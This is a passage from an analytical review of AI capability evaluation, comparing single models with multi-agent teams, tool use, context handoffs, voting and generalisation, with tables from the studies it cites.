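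A Shapley split may be useful if several companies have built a system together and need a rule for sharing the income. It can't show where the system's boundary is, because somebody has to choose the parts before doing the calculation. For most practical purposes, the original scores are more helpful. An engineer considering removing the tools needs to know that the score will fall from 70 to 40, which the Shapley value of 15 doesn't show.

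Real cases can be harder to divide between model and tool, because a model may make its own tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run programs. For a game set in a maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize describes results in this harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such help. That is fair as a comparison with people. But these programs, unlike a calculator supplied by an engineer, were Astra's own work, and it was given only a place to run them.

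People can also credit one model with another model's work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines statements by the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI that AGI had arrived, or seemed to have, with Astra. Within days, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then translated it into a formal language and verified it. The announcement therefore doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof alone.

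## Can several coordinating models do what one model cannot?

In a multi-agent system, several model instances divide a task and pass messages to one another. Suppose a planner and four workers multiply four-digit numbers correctly more often than a single model does. The team may do better because it divides the work, or because it runs a model at least five times for each multiplication. A single model that answered five times and gave its most common answer might do just as well. A fair test therefore has to give the single model as much computing as the team, so that gains from extra computing aren't attributed to the team's architecture.

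### Messages and lost information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the single model to win a fair test. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single model's context, and M the messages that the last member of a team works from. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much C reveals about Y. The team makes M out of C, so a result called the data processing inequality applies:

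I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

Processing a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any. If one worker summarises a ten-page report in a paragraph, a colleague who reads only that paragraph can't learn anything about the answer that wasn't in the report.

This limits accuracy too. A predictor that has C could write the same messages itself and then apply whatever rule the last member uses to get from M to an answer. The best possible predictor with C is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible predictor with M.

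Real models may be far from the best possible predictor. Tran and Kiela say that their argument assumes perfect use of context, whereas real models overlook things in long texts. The inequality also doesn't measure how hard the answer is to work out. The question "4,732 × 5,816" already determines the product, so a note of the four partial products adds no information, but it leaves only an addition to do. The argument doesn't apply if the workers look up facts that the single model never sees.

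Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets in which each answer requires combining several facts. The single model and the team had the same limit on thinking tokens, meaning the text a model writes while it reasons, without the prompt or the final answer. There were five kinds of team:

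- Sequential: a planner lists ordered steps, workers carry them out in turn, and another model combines the results.
- Subtasks: workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each get the whole question.
- Debate: two models answer and then criticise each other's answers.
- Ensemble: several models answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

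The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| Thinking tokens | Single model | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
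| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Most of the teams did better than the single model with 100 tokens, but that is too few for any useful reasoning. From 500 tokens on, the single model had the highest average, though with 10,000 tokens it led the team with roles by only 0.3 points. Debate beat it by 3 to 5 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro answered MuSiQue questions, a difference that Tran and Kiela attribute to statistical error. The results support the claim that a single model is usually no worse than a team, which is weaker than the claim that it is better.

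The systems didn't use the same share of their token limits. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged fewer than 300 visible thinking tokens per question when it worked alone, while the sequential team averaged about 500. The single model still answered more MuSiQue questions correctly, 33.1% against 28.7%.

The two systems also failed on different questions. Out of 1,175, the single model got 124 right that the team missed, and the team got 72 right that the single model missed. Some of this may be luck. But in the 72 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning 42% of the time and in the single model's only 12.5% of the time, so the team's wider search probably helped. In the 124 cases, the team tended to drift from the question. Zhu and Cai mention a similar drift in long debates between models.

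Tran and Kiela then damaged the context to see what happens when a model can't use it well. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones or a mask symbol, the sequential team overtook the single Qwen3 model, but the single model stayed slightly ahead when they deleted 70% of the tokens or added irrelevant sentences.

### Tasks on which teams win or lose

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects on longer tasks that require tools. It compared a single model with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every system had the same tools and the same total limit on reasoning rounds. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting jobs from the game Minecraft, the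 single model succeeded 56.8% of the time and the four kinds of team between 17.0% and 34.6%, a relative loss of 39% to 70%. On the other four sets, the relative changes ranged from −35% to +9%.

Kim and colleagues looked at records of the runs to find out why. To make a diorite wall, a single model looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a team, one member researched the recipe, a second checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third crafted the wall. In finance, a single model had to search the news and then company filings, and made little progress with either, while team members could search different sources at the same time.

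They also found that teams tend to score lower than a single model once that model succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is a rough tendency. Their statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in results, and one kind of team scored 66.4% on a set of office tasks where the single model already scored 62.9%.

A team's design seems to matter more than its size. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares six programs that design teams automatically with a much simpler method, which takes the most common of five answers from one model. The simple method usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Many of the automatic designs were hardly teams at all. Seven of the 14 final designs from one program, AFlow, just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. This is a bit like the "serial collapse"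 that Moonshot AI saw in training, because a system laid out as a team works as one model.

The same researchers then wrote a task that ought to suit a team. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by several investors. The system must work out the dates on which each investor could have reached a given profit or loss, and then who did so first or last. In a team that the researchers designed themselves, one model turned the problem into a structured list. For each investor, a second model copied out the relevant prices, and a third did the arithmetic from that extract alone. An ordinary program ran these steps for all the investors at once and compared the results.

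The designed team raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5%, at a cost similar to answering five times and voting. The smaller GPT-OSS-120B rose from 26.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o hardly improved because it still made mistakes in finding prices and calculating with them. But GPT-5's 39.5-point gain doesn't show what several models can do that one can't, because the researchers also supplied a plan and had a program make the final comparison. A closer test would give a single model the same plan and program and let it deal with one investor at a time.

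Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for teams in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task is Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed with more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models the exact procedure for a ten-disk version and found that their failures fitted a build-up of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning.

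Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. The system chose each move by a vote among several calls, and it made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They call this a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution to a problem that a single-agent system can't solve.

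The paper acknowledges that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. The model instances were given the strategy, so the result shows that they can follow instructions for a very long time, not that they can plan. In a smaller experiment, however, the instances had to decide how to split up the work. With enough votes, they got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones, better than the same model did alone.

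### Long contexts and handoffs

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) argues that these results are less contradictory than they look. In its mathematical model, a long context makes each step more likely to fail. Starting a new instance with a short context avoids this, but requires a handoff, in which one instance passes its work to the next through a message or summary. Each handoff may leave out something important.

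The risk of a step can be measured by g, the negative natural logarithm of the chance that it succeeds. If steps fail independently, the chance that they all succeed is e^−G, where G is the sum of their risks.

Their example is a ledger in which each step records one transaction. With c tokens in the context, the risk of a step is g = 0.002 + 0.000005c. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens and every transaction adds 400. A summary takes up 300 tokens, and each handoff adds 0.02 to the total risk. (Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible and didn't measure them.)

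For a single model, the context at step t is 1,000 + 400t tokens, so the risk at that step is 0.007 + 0.002t. Over five steps the risks add up to 0.065, so the chance of success is e^−0.065, or about 94%. Over 100 steps they add up to 10.8, and the chance of success is about 0.002%.

Now suppose a new instance takes over every five steps. The first instance has a total risk of 0.065, as before. Each of the other 19 also has a summary in its context, which raises its risk to 0.0725, and each handoff adds another 0.02. The total is 0.065 + 19 × 0.0925 = 1.8225, so the chance of success is about 16%. The table compares this with a single model and with a handoff after every step.

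| Steps | One model throughout | New instance every five steps | New instance every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% | 88% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

Handing over too often is also a mistake. For long tasks in which risk rises steadily with context, Anchan and Sen show that the best number of steps per instance is about √(2h/r), where h is the risk added by a handoff and r is the extra risk that each step adds to the next. Here h is 0.02 and r is 0.000005 × 400 = 0.002, which gives about 4.5 steps.

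If g didn't depend on the length of the context, handoffs would only do harm, and one model should do ledgers of any length. Tran and Kiela reach this conclusion by assuming that the single model uses its context perfectly. Our account also fits the other results fairly well. Making a diorite wall takes three steps, so the context never gets long enough to be a problem, and handoffs hurt the team without any benefit. In the share-price task, a single model has to read long tables, while each worker in the designed team reads only a short extract.

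Anchan and Sen then tested their model on real ledgers, using the small language model gpt-oss-20b. Some entries referred back to transactions up to 12 steps earlier, so a summary could easily omit something that mattered later. In the single-model runs, the failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with more than 36,000. They measured this curve and the penalty for a handoff, then used both to calculate how often each system should succeed. They ran both systems on 100 ledgers of each length.

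| Transactions | One model, predicted | One model, observed | New instance every five, predicted | New instance every five, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures exclude percentage fees, because one mistake in the balance makes every later fee wrong. The results are similar if success means getting the final balance exactly right: 49% against 64% for 20 transactions, 4% against 18% for 50, and 0% against 10% for 100.

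This is good evidence that fresh contexts can help, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers settled the details of their analysis after all the runs had finished. Their estimate of the handoff penalty is so uncertain that the true value could be zero. They also predicted that handoffs would start to do more good than harm at ten transactions, but ran nothing shorter than 20.

The test also shows that "equal computing" is hard to define. On ledgers of 20 transactions, the system with handoffs wrote about twice as many tokens as the single model, mostly in its summaries. On the longest ledgers, which had 100 transactions, both wrote about 10,000 tokens. But the single model reread its growing context at every step, so it processed 2 million input tokens per ledger, compared with 200,000 for the other system. The single model therefore did worse on these ledgers with about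 the same amount of computing if only output is counted, and with far more if input is counted too.

Whether a long context causes failures also depends on what counts as a failure. In a separate experiment, Anchan and Sen put irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The model gave a wrong number 5.5% of the time with no extra text and 6% of the time with about 63,000 tokens in context. But it left out the required answer line 25.5% of the time with the long context and never with the short one. In 47 of those 51 cases, the number was right. A fresh context could therefore help a great deal if the capability in question is producing answers that another program can read, but it had almost nothing to improve if the capability is arithmetic.

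### Voting and shared errors

Fresh contexts aren't enough for very long tasks. Even if handoffs cost nothing, instances that each handle five steps would finish the invented 100-step ledger only about 24% of the time, because each step still carries some risk. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had their model instances vote on each move until one option was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right move wins with probability

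pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

GPT-4.1 mini made a mistake on roughly one move in 1,000, so p is about 0.999. If k is 1, which means there is no vote, the chance of 1,048,575 correct moves in a row is practically zero. If k is 2, the chance is about 35%, and if k is 3, it is about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, which takes at least three million calls. They also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

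Voting would not have made up for unreliable handoffs. In Towers of Hanoi, an instance can pass on the complete position of the disks, so the handoff loses nothing unless the instance miscopies that position. If each handoff had a 0.02 chance of failing, as in the invented ledger, the chance of finishing a million steps would be practically zero however good the voting was.

Voting also amplifies whichever answer is more common, right or wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote that continues until one answer leads by three (k = 3) picks the right answer only about 23% of the time.

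The formula assumes that votes are independent, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Move 10,241 in the million-step run took 18 votes to settle. The top disk on one peg was disk 2, but some instances read the list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and voted to move disk 13 onto that peg, which is illegal. The right move eventually won, but one wrong move would have spoiled the whole run.

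Anchan and Sen calculate how much shared errors limit voting. Suppose a model fails 5.5% of the time on a step. If five samples fail independently, the majority is wrong about 0.15% of the time. But suppose 12% of the time something about the question makes all the samples succeed or fail together. The majority of five is then wrong about 0.8% of the time, and adding more votes cannot bring this below 0.12 × 5.5% = 0.66%. Over 100 steps, even that minimum error rate leaves only about a 52% chance of getting every step right.

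A designer can use the same figure to decide whether to spend a large computing budget on more votes or on letting one model think for longer. Enough votes can bring the error rate close to 0.66%, so voting is the better choice if longer thinking can only reduce it to 2%, but not if longer thinking can reduce it to 0.3%. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models, so that the voters share fewer mistakes.

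### What counts as a collective ability

A natural definition is that a group has a collective ability if it can reliably do a task that none of its members can do alone. But whether a member can do the task alone depends on how much time it gets, how often it can start again and whether it can keep notes.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, allow a member very little. They compare one answer from one copy of a model with a combination of answers from several copies, and prove that combining can produce something new only in certain ways:

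- The combined answer may be one that no copy could produce. If every copy invents a few references when asked for a reading list, keeping only the references that appear on two copies' lists may give a cleaner list than either copy could write.
- It may bring together more features than a prompt can get from one copy at once, such as several topics in one list.
- It may avoid an extreme. Each copy's answer may be at some limit of what the model can do, while the combined answer is not.

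In the second and third cases, the model may be able to produce the combined answer even though the designer can't write a prompt that gets it to do so. The group then makes up for poor prompting, so it would be misleading to say that the group can do something its members can't. Harding and Sharadin similarly distinguish what a model can do from what it does under a particular prompt.

More reasoning time does not always let a single model match a group. When Tran and Kiela raised the single model's limit from 2,000 to 10,000 thinking tokens, its average score rose by only half a point. In the ledger test, the single model reasoned longer as its context grew but failed more often.

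Fresh contexts matter much more. If every member of a team is a copy of one model, a program can run that model as the planner, save its message, clear the context, run the model again as the first worker, and so on. Each call receives the same input as the corresponding team member would, so the work will be just as good. Meyerson and colleagues' system could run on one copy of GPT-4.1 mini, called more than three million times. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same step-by-step method for Towers of Hanoi, but describes it as a single model that sees only the current state. Anchan and Sen treat a model that clears its own context as equivalent to a team with handoffs, and call the second agent "incidental".

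A single model with fresh contexts counts as having the ability if "a single model" includes the program that clears the context, saves the messages and counts the votes. Without that program, in one long conversation, the model doesn't have it. We think about people the same way. An accountant who stops every evening, writes a summary and starts from it the next morning is still one accountant, though she might well fail if she had to do the whole ledger in one sitting without notes.

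Under the equivalence claim, a team and a single model that plays every part in turn are equally capable, unless the task has a deadline. Twenty instances can examine 20 investors in about the time one instance takes to examine one. If the answer is due within a minute, the team may manage it when the single model can't.

A team of different models is harder to replace with one of its members. Suppose one model can read X-rays but knows little about drugs, and another knows drugs well but can't process images. Neither can choose a treatment from an X-ray, however many times it starts afresh, but the two together might. (The "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, that general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower systems, relies on combinations like this.) A tester can check whether the pair has a collective ability by giving each model alone as much computing, as many fresh contexts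 and as many notes as the pair had, and seeing whether each still fails.

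## Do systems with equal test scores generalise equally?

Equal scores on a test don't guarantee equal performance on anything else. For example, the functions f(a, b) = a + b and g(a, b) = 10(a − b) both give 20 for 11 and 9, 40 for 22 and 18, and 60 for 33 and 27. They agree whenever a and b are in the ratio 11 to 9, so they get equal scores on any test made up of such pairs, however many questions it has. But for 15 and 8, f gives 23 and g gives 70.

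Language models can disagree in this way. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, gave models examples that redefined the minus sign but fitted more than one rule. Asked for 15 − 8, some models answered 23 and others 70. Chang argues that each model applied the rule that its earlier training had made more likely.

The general objection to the equivalence claim is that two systems can give the same output for every input in a test but different outputs for any input outside it. Predicting where they will differ requires another kind of evidence, and architecture is the obvious candidate.

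How well a test score predicts performance on new inputs depends on how closely they resemble the test. Suppose a system fails on a share ε of the questions a test draws from, and no question comes up more than c times as often in use as in the test. The system then fails in use at most cε of the time. For example, if it fails on 1% of the test's multiplication problems, and no problem comes up more than ten times as often in a customer's use as in the test, it fails for that customer at most 10% of the time. If the customer uses five-digit numbers and the test had none, no value of c is large enough, and the score sets no limit on failures.

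### Longer numbers and missing calculators

Suppose a dense network gets each digit of a product right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The product of two four-digit numbers has up to eight digits, and the network gets about 92% of eight-digit products completely right (0.99⁸). Two twelve-digit numbers can have a 24-digit product, and the network gets about 79% of those right (0.99²⁴). To get 99% of eight-digit products right, like the four systems in the original example, it would need to get each digit right about 99.87% of the time. It would then get about 97% of 24-digit products right.

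These estimates are probably too generous. A middle digit in the longer product depends on up to 12 products of single digits, compared with four in the shorter one, so each digit is harder to get right.

A model with a calculator should keep nearly the same accuracy at both lengths if the calculator stores whole numbers exactly. If the model writes a malformed command 1% of the time, it scores about 99% on both. But if a customer switches off the calculator, the score may fall to almost zero, while the dense network works as well as before. A test of four-digit products with the calculator switched on reveals neither weakness.

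Tools can also help a network learn a method that works for longer problems. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports this for state space models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. The researchers gave these and other networks an external memory, trained them to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by one- or two-digit numbers, and then tested them on longer numbers.

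### Systematicity and module networks

The argument that networks need built-in structure is older than language models. In 1988, the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that any English speaker who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. They thought that people have it because the mind combines symbols according to rules, and that nothing about neural networks guarantees it. Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks trained on "jump", "run twice" and "walk twice" failed badly at interpreting "jump twice".

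In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested whether built-in structure helps networks generalise. The networks received small images of five letters and digits and answered questions such as "Is there an A left of a B?". With 36 characters and four spatial relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character. The networks therefore trained on 144 questions, with many different images for each, and were tested on the other 4,896.

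The researchers compared general-purpose networks with module networks, which are built from small networks connected to suit the question. In the best design, a tree, one module handles the first character, another handles the second, and a third combines their outputs. This design got almost every unseen question right. The same modules arranged in a chain, each passing its output to the next, did barely better than guessing. Yet when training covered all 5,040 questions, the chain and two of the general-purpose networks, FiLM and MAC, had little difficulty.

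The researchers then let some module networks learn part of their own structure. The table gives the average percentage of wrong answers, where guessing would give 50%.

| Network | One partner per character in training | 18 partners |
|---|---|---|
| MAC, a general-purpose network | 13.7% | 0.5% |
| Modules, 90% initial probability of a tree | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Modules, 50% initial probability of a tree | 1.6% | 0.2% |
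| Modules, 10% initial probability of a tree | 31.9% | 4.0% |
| Modules in a tree that learn which words to use | 27.2% | 0.2% |

This is good evidence that networks that can all learn a task may differ greatly in how well they handle new combinations, and that their architecture can explain why. But the researchers knew what form the questions would take and chose the tree to match. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) makes the same point about its own comparison, noting that module networks given the best layout can't be compared directly with networks that lack it.

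Architecture also left much of the variation unexplained. All 15 runs of MAC on the hardest version used the same design, but only three succeeded, getting about 0.5% of unseen questions wrong. In those three, MAC had learned to attend to the two characters separately. More varied training also helped. When each character had two partners instead of one, nine out of ten runs of the last network in the table were almost perfect.

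*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) still cites module networks in support of AI with separate parts for vision, hearing and language. In Luthra's own small experiment, dividing a language model's internal representations by meaning made its features more stable. That may be useful, but it doesn't show that the model would do better on new combinations.

Lake and Baroni themselves later produced some of the best evidence that built-in structure is unnecessary. In 2023, they trained an ordinary transformer on a series of small invented tasks in which word meanings kept changing, so it had to work out new combinations from a few examples. It then did about as well as people at interpreting instructions in an unfamiliar artificial language. It still failed when outputs were longer or sentences more complex than those in its training.

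By 2026, large language models could handle many simple combinations that earlier networks had failed on. Chang gave leading models two examples in which a minus sign meant addition, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7. When asked for 8 − 3, every model tested answered 11. Larger changes can still lower scores, as they did with the rewritten Putnam problems, so it remains unclear how long or unfamiliar a combination has to be before a model fails.

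### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made the best-known recent case that good scores can hide a failure to generalise. They used puzzles, including Towers of Hanoi, that can be made larger without changing the rules. They compared reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering, with versions of the same models that don't. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both failed completely on large ones. A test that used only small puzzles would have missed the reasoning models' advantage.

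With Towers of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they were well below their output limit, and giving them the solution method didn't help. The failures were uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training.

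In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the Claude Opus model, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. A list of moves for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they were usually right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran only a few trials.

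Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper, dropping the impossible river crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that the collapse comes well before the token limit. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's rate, and the first mistake typically came around move 40.

A model's score can collapse suddenly even if the model is still following the method. A system that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish a 31-move puzzle 73% of the time, but a 255-move puzzle only 8% of the time. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't make Claude go wrong earlier with twelve disks than with ten. But a model can score near zero on the whole puzzle and still have a fairly high success rate on each move.

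*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so answer length was no longer a problem, but the model still struggled with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model working together began to struggle at four disks, mostly because they moved disks back and forth without making progress. When the researchers used only river crossings that have a solution, the model could get 100 pairs across in a boat for four people. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three.

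The 100-pair puzzle has a long but simple solution. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time, which takes 197 crossings and never separates anyone from their partner. The number of moves a task requires is therefore a poor guide to how far it is from what a model can do.

Shojaee and colleagues didn't allow tools because they wanted to study reasoning. They compare this to a teacher who bans software from a calculus exam to find out what the student understands. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment tests how a model performs when it has to do everything itself. If Lawsen's models could also run their programs, the same short program would print the moves for 8 or 15 disks. The million-step run solved an even larger puzzle with many short calls to a small model. So the failure at eight disks was a limit of particular models under particular conditions.

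Adding a tool can make it harder to predict how a system will generalise. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that running code raised models' final scores by up to 19.3 percentage points but made their written reasoning shallower, and less coherent the more they used the tool. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested six models on five sets of image questions. The models often called a tool and then did not use its output, and a minority of runs accounted for most of the gains. Two systems with equal scores may therefore perform very differently without the tool.

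### One skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose behaviour can be seen in full. Each network takes the position of a point and returns a colour, so running it on every point produces a picture. The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second to draw the same skull by the usual method of many small adjustments that reduce errors. The two pictures look identical.

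The networks produce the picture in different ways. The bred network represents the skull's symmetry early on, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network doesn't represent the two sides as symmetric until its last layer. Changing a single connection in the bred network could widen the mouth or make an eye wink, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces and mixes up things that ought to be separate.

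This objection to the equivalence claim is weaker than it may appear. The networks produce the same output at every point in the picture, so they are equally capable of drawing this skull. They may differ in how well they could learn to draw another face, and Kumar and colleagues expect the bred network to do better. Their evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from changing one connection at a time, which isn't the same as training. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two internal representations can match on all observed data and still respond differently to interventions on them.

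The skull networks don't support judging a system by its architecture either. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the bred network as a stack of layers, then gave the trained network the same layout, starting from new random connections. The networks differ because of how they acquired their parameters, and a diagram of their parts wouldn't show that difference.

The evidence about large models is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals all three times. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. Kumar and colleagues say it may have found a single way to add, or may just have separate methods that cover more cases. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. This may be a sign of fractured knowledge, or the model may simply have known less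 about apes' hands. The skulls show that a very small network can behave perfectly despite internal disorder, but not how common such disorder is in large language models.

### Must one network compromise between tasks?

In *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove that monolithic systems generalise worse than teams of specialists. Their first argument, the "Average Trap", is that a single network trained on many tasks must end up with parameters that aren't the best for any of them.

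In their notation, θ stands for a network's parameters, and task k makes up a share αₖ of the work. The task's loss, a measure of error, is lowest when the parameters are θₖ. A monolithic learner instead finds the parameters θ₀ that minimise the average loss over all tasks. Compared with a set of specialists, its average loss is higher by approximately

Σ (αₖ / 2) (θ₀ − θₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (θ₀ − θₖ)

Here Hₖ describes how sharply the loss for task k rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

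For example, suppose half of all requests are to double a number x and half are to multiply it by five. A network with one parameter, θ, always answers θx. Let its losses on the two tasks be (θ − 2)² and (θ − 5)² respectively. The average loss is lowest at θ = 3.5, where the network gets both tasks wrong, with a loss of 2.25 on each. Two specialist networks, one for each task, with θ = 2 and θ = 5, would make no mistakes.

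The compromise disappears if the network is large enough to distinguish the tasks. Let s be 0 when the request is to double x and 1 when it is to multiply x by five, and let the network output (a + bs)x. With a = 2 and b = 3, it does both tasks perfectly. The proof rules this out by assuming that the tasks have different best parameters and that each task's loss rises in every direction from its best point. But when s = 0, changing b doesn't change the output, so the loss doesn't rise in that direction. Large networks generally have many such directions.

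The router in Liao and colleagues' system also has to tell the tasks apart to choose the right specialist. If the input contains enough information for this, a large enough single network can use it too. Otherwise, the router will make mistakes too.

They acknowledge that real networks don't satisfy the assumption about losses, but say that the conclusion holds as long as the tasks pull the parameters in conflicting directions. Such conflicts can make training harder, but in the example none remains once a = 2 and b = 3, because neither task can be improved. In the next part of the paper, they even assume a network with unlimited parameters that can fit all its training data, and such a network has no need to compromise on that data.

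Their second argument is about how much data a learner needs. They say a monolithic learner's error falls roughly as N^(−1/D), where N is the number of training examples and D is the number of input dimensions. With K specialists, each facing a problem with at most d dimensions, the error is roughly K × N^(−1/d). If D = 20, d = 4, K = 5 and N is 100 million, these formulas give an error of about 0.40 for the monolithic learner and 0.05 for the specialists.

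But the first formula is for the worst case, in which the data may fill all 20 dimensions. Liao and colleagues assume elsewhere that real data lies on much simpler surfaces. This can help a single learner too, but the comparison counts the benefit only for the team. Suppose that all the examples lie along a line in a 20-dimensional space, and a single learner answers each question by copying the answer to the nearest example. With enough examples, one will usually be close by on the line, and the other 19 dimensions hardly matter.

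A weaker version of their claim is still plausible. A small network may well have to compromise, and a built-in division of labour can make learning easier, as it usually did in Mittal and colleagues' experiments. Liao and colleagues say that a mixture of experts has the basic advantage of routing, so even this version doesn't require separate models.

### Learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed comparing systems by their intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently they acquire new skills, taking into account what their designers built in, how much experience they have had and how unfamiliar the tasks are. On this view, a high score at multiplication is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve it by adding a calculator or a million training examples.

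A better test would use an invented operation. Suppose a ⊕ b means ab + a, so 3 ⊕ 4 is 15, and each system gets five examples before answering new questions. A complete multiplication table can't learn the operation. A language model might work out the rule and then use its calculator to apply it, which would show that having a calculator doesn't prevent learning.

Chollet's ARC tests are based on this idea. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out what change turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system for these puzzles in which one model describes the patterns and another writes a Python program to carry out the change. The new skill is stored in the program, and the models' parameters don't change.

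ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring efficiency because it counts a player's actions. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% shows that current AI can learn at least some new tasks very efficiently, although the model needed the right harness.

Learning is still behaviour, so Chollet's view gives no reason to judge capability by architecture. A tester can count how many examples or actions a system needs. But Chollet's measure also requires facts about the system's past. If two systems each learn a game in 20 moves, but only one has practised on thousands of similar games, Chollet would rate the other as more intelligent. A defender of the equivalence claim can accept that the systems differ in intelligence in Chollet's sense and still hold that they are equally capable of learning that game.

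### Testing more widely

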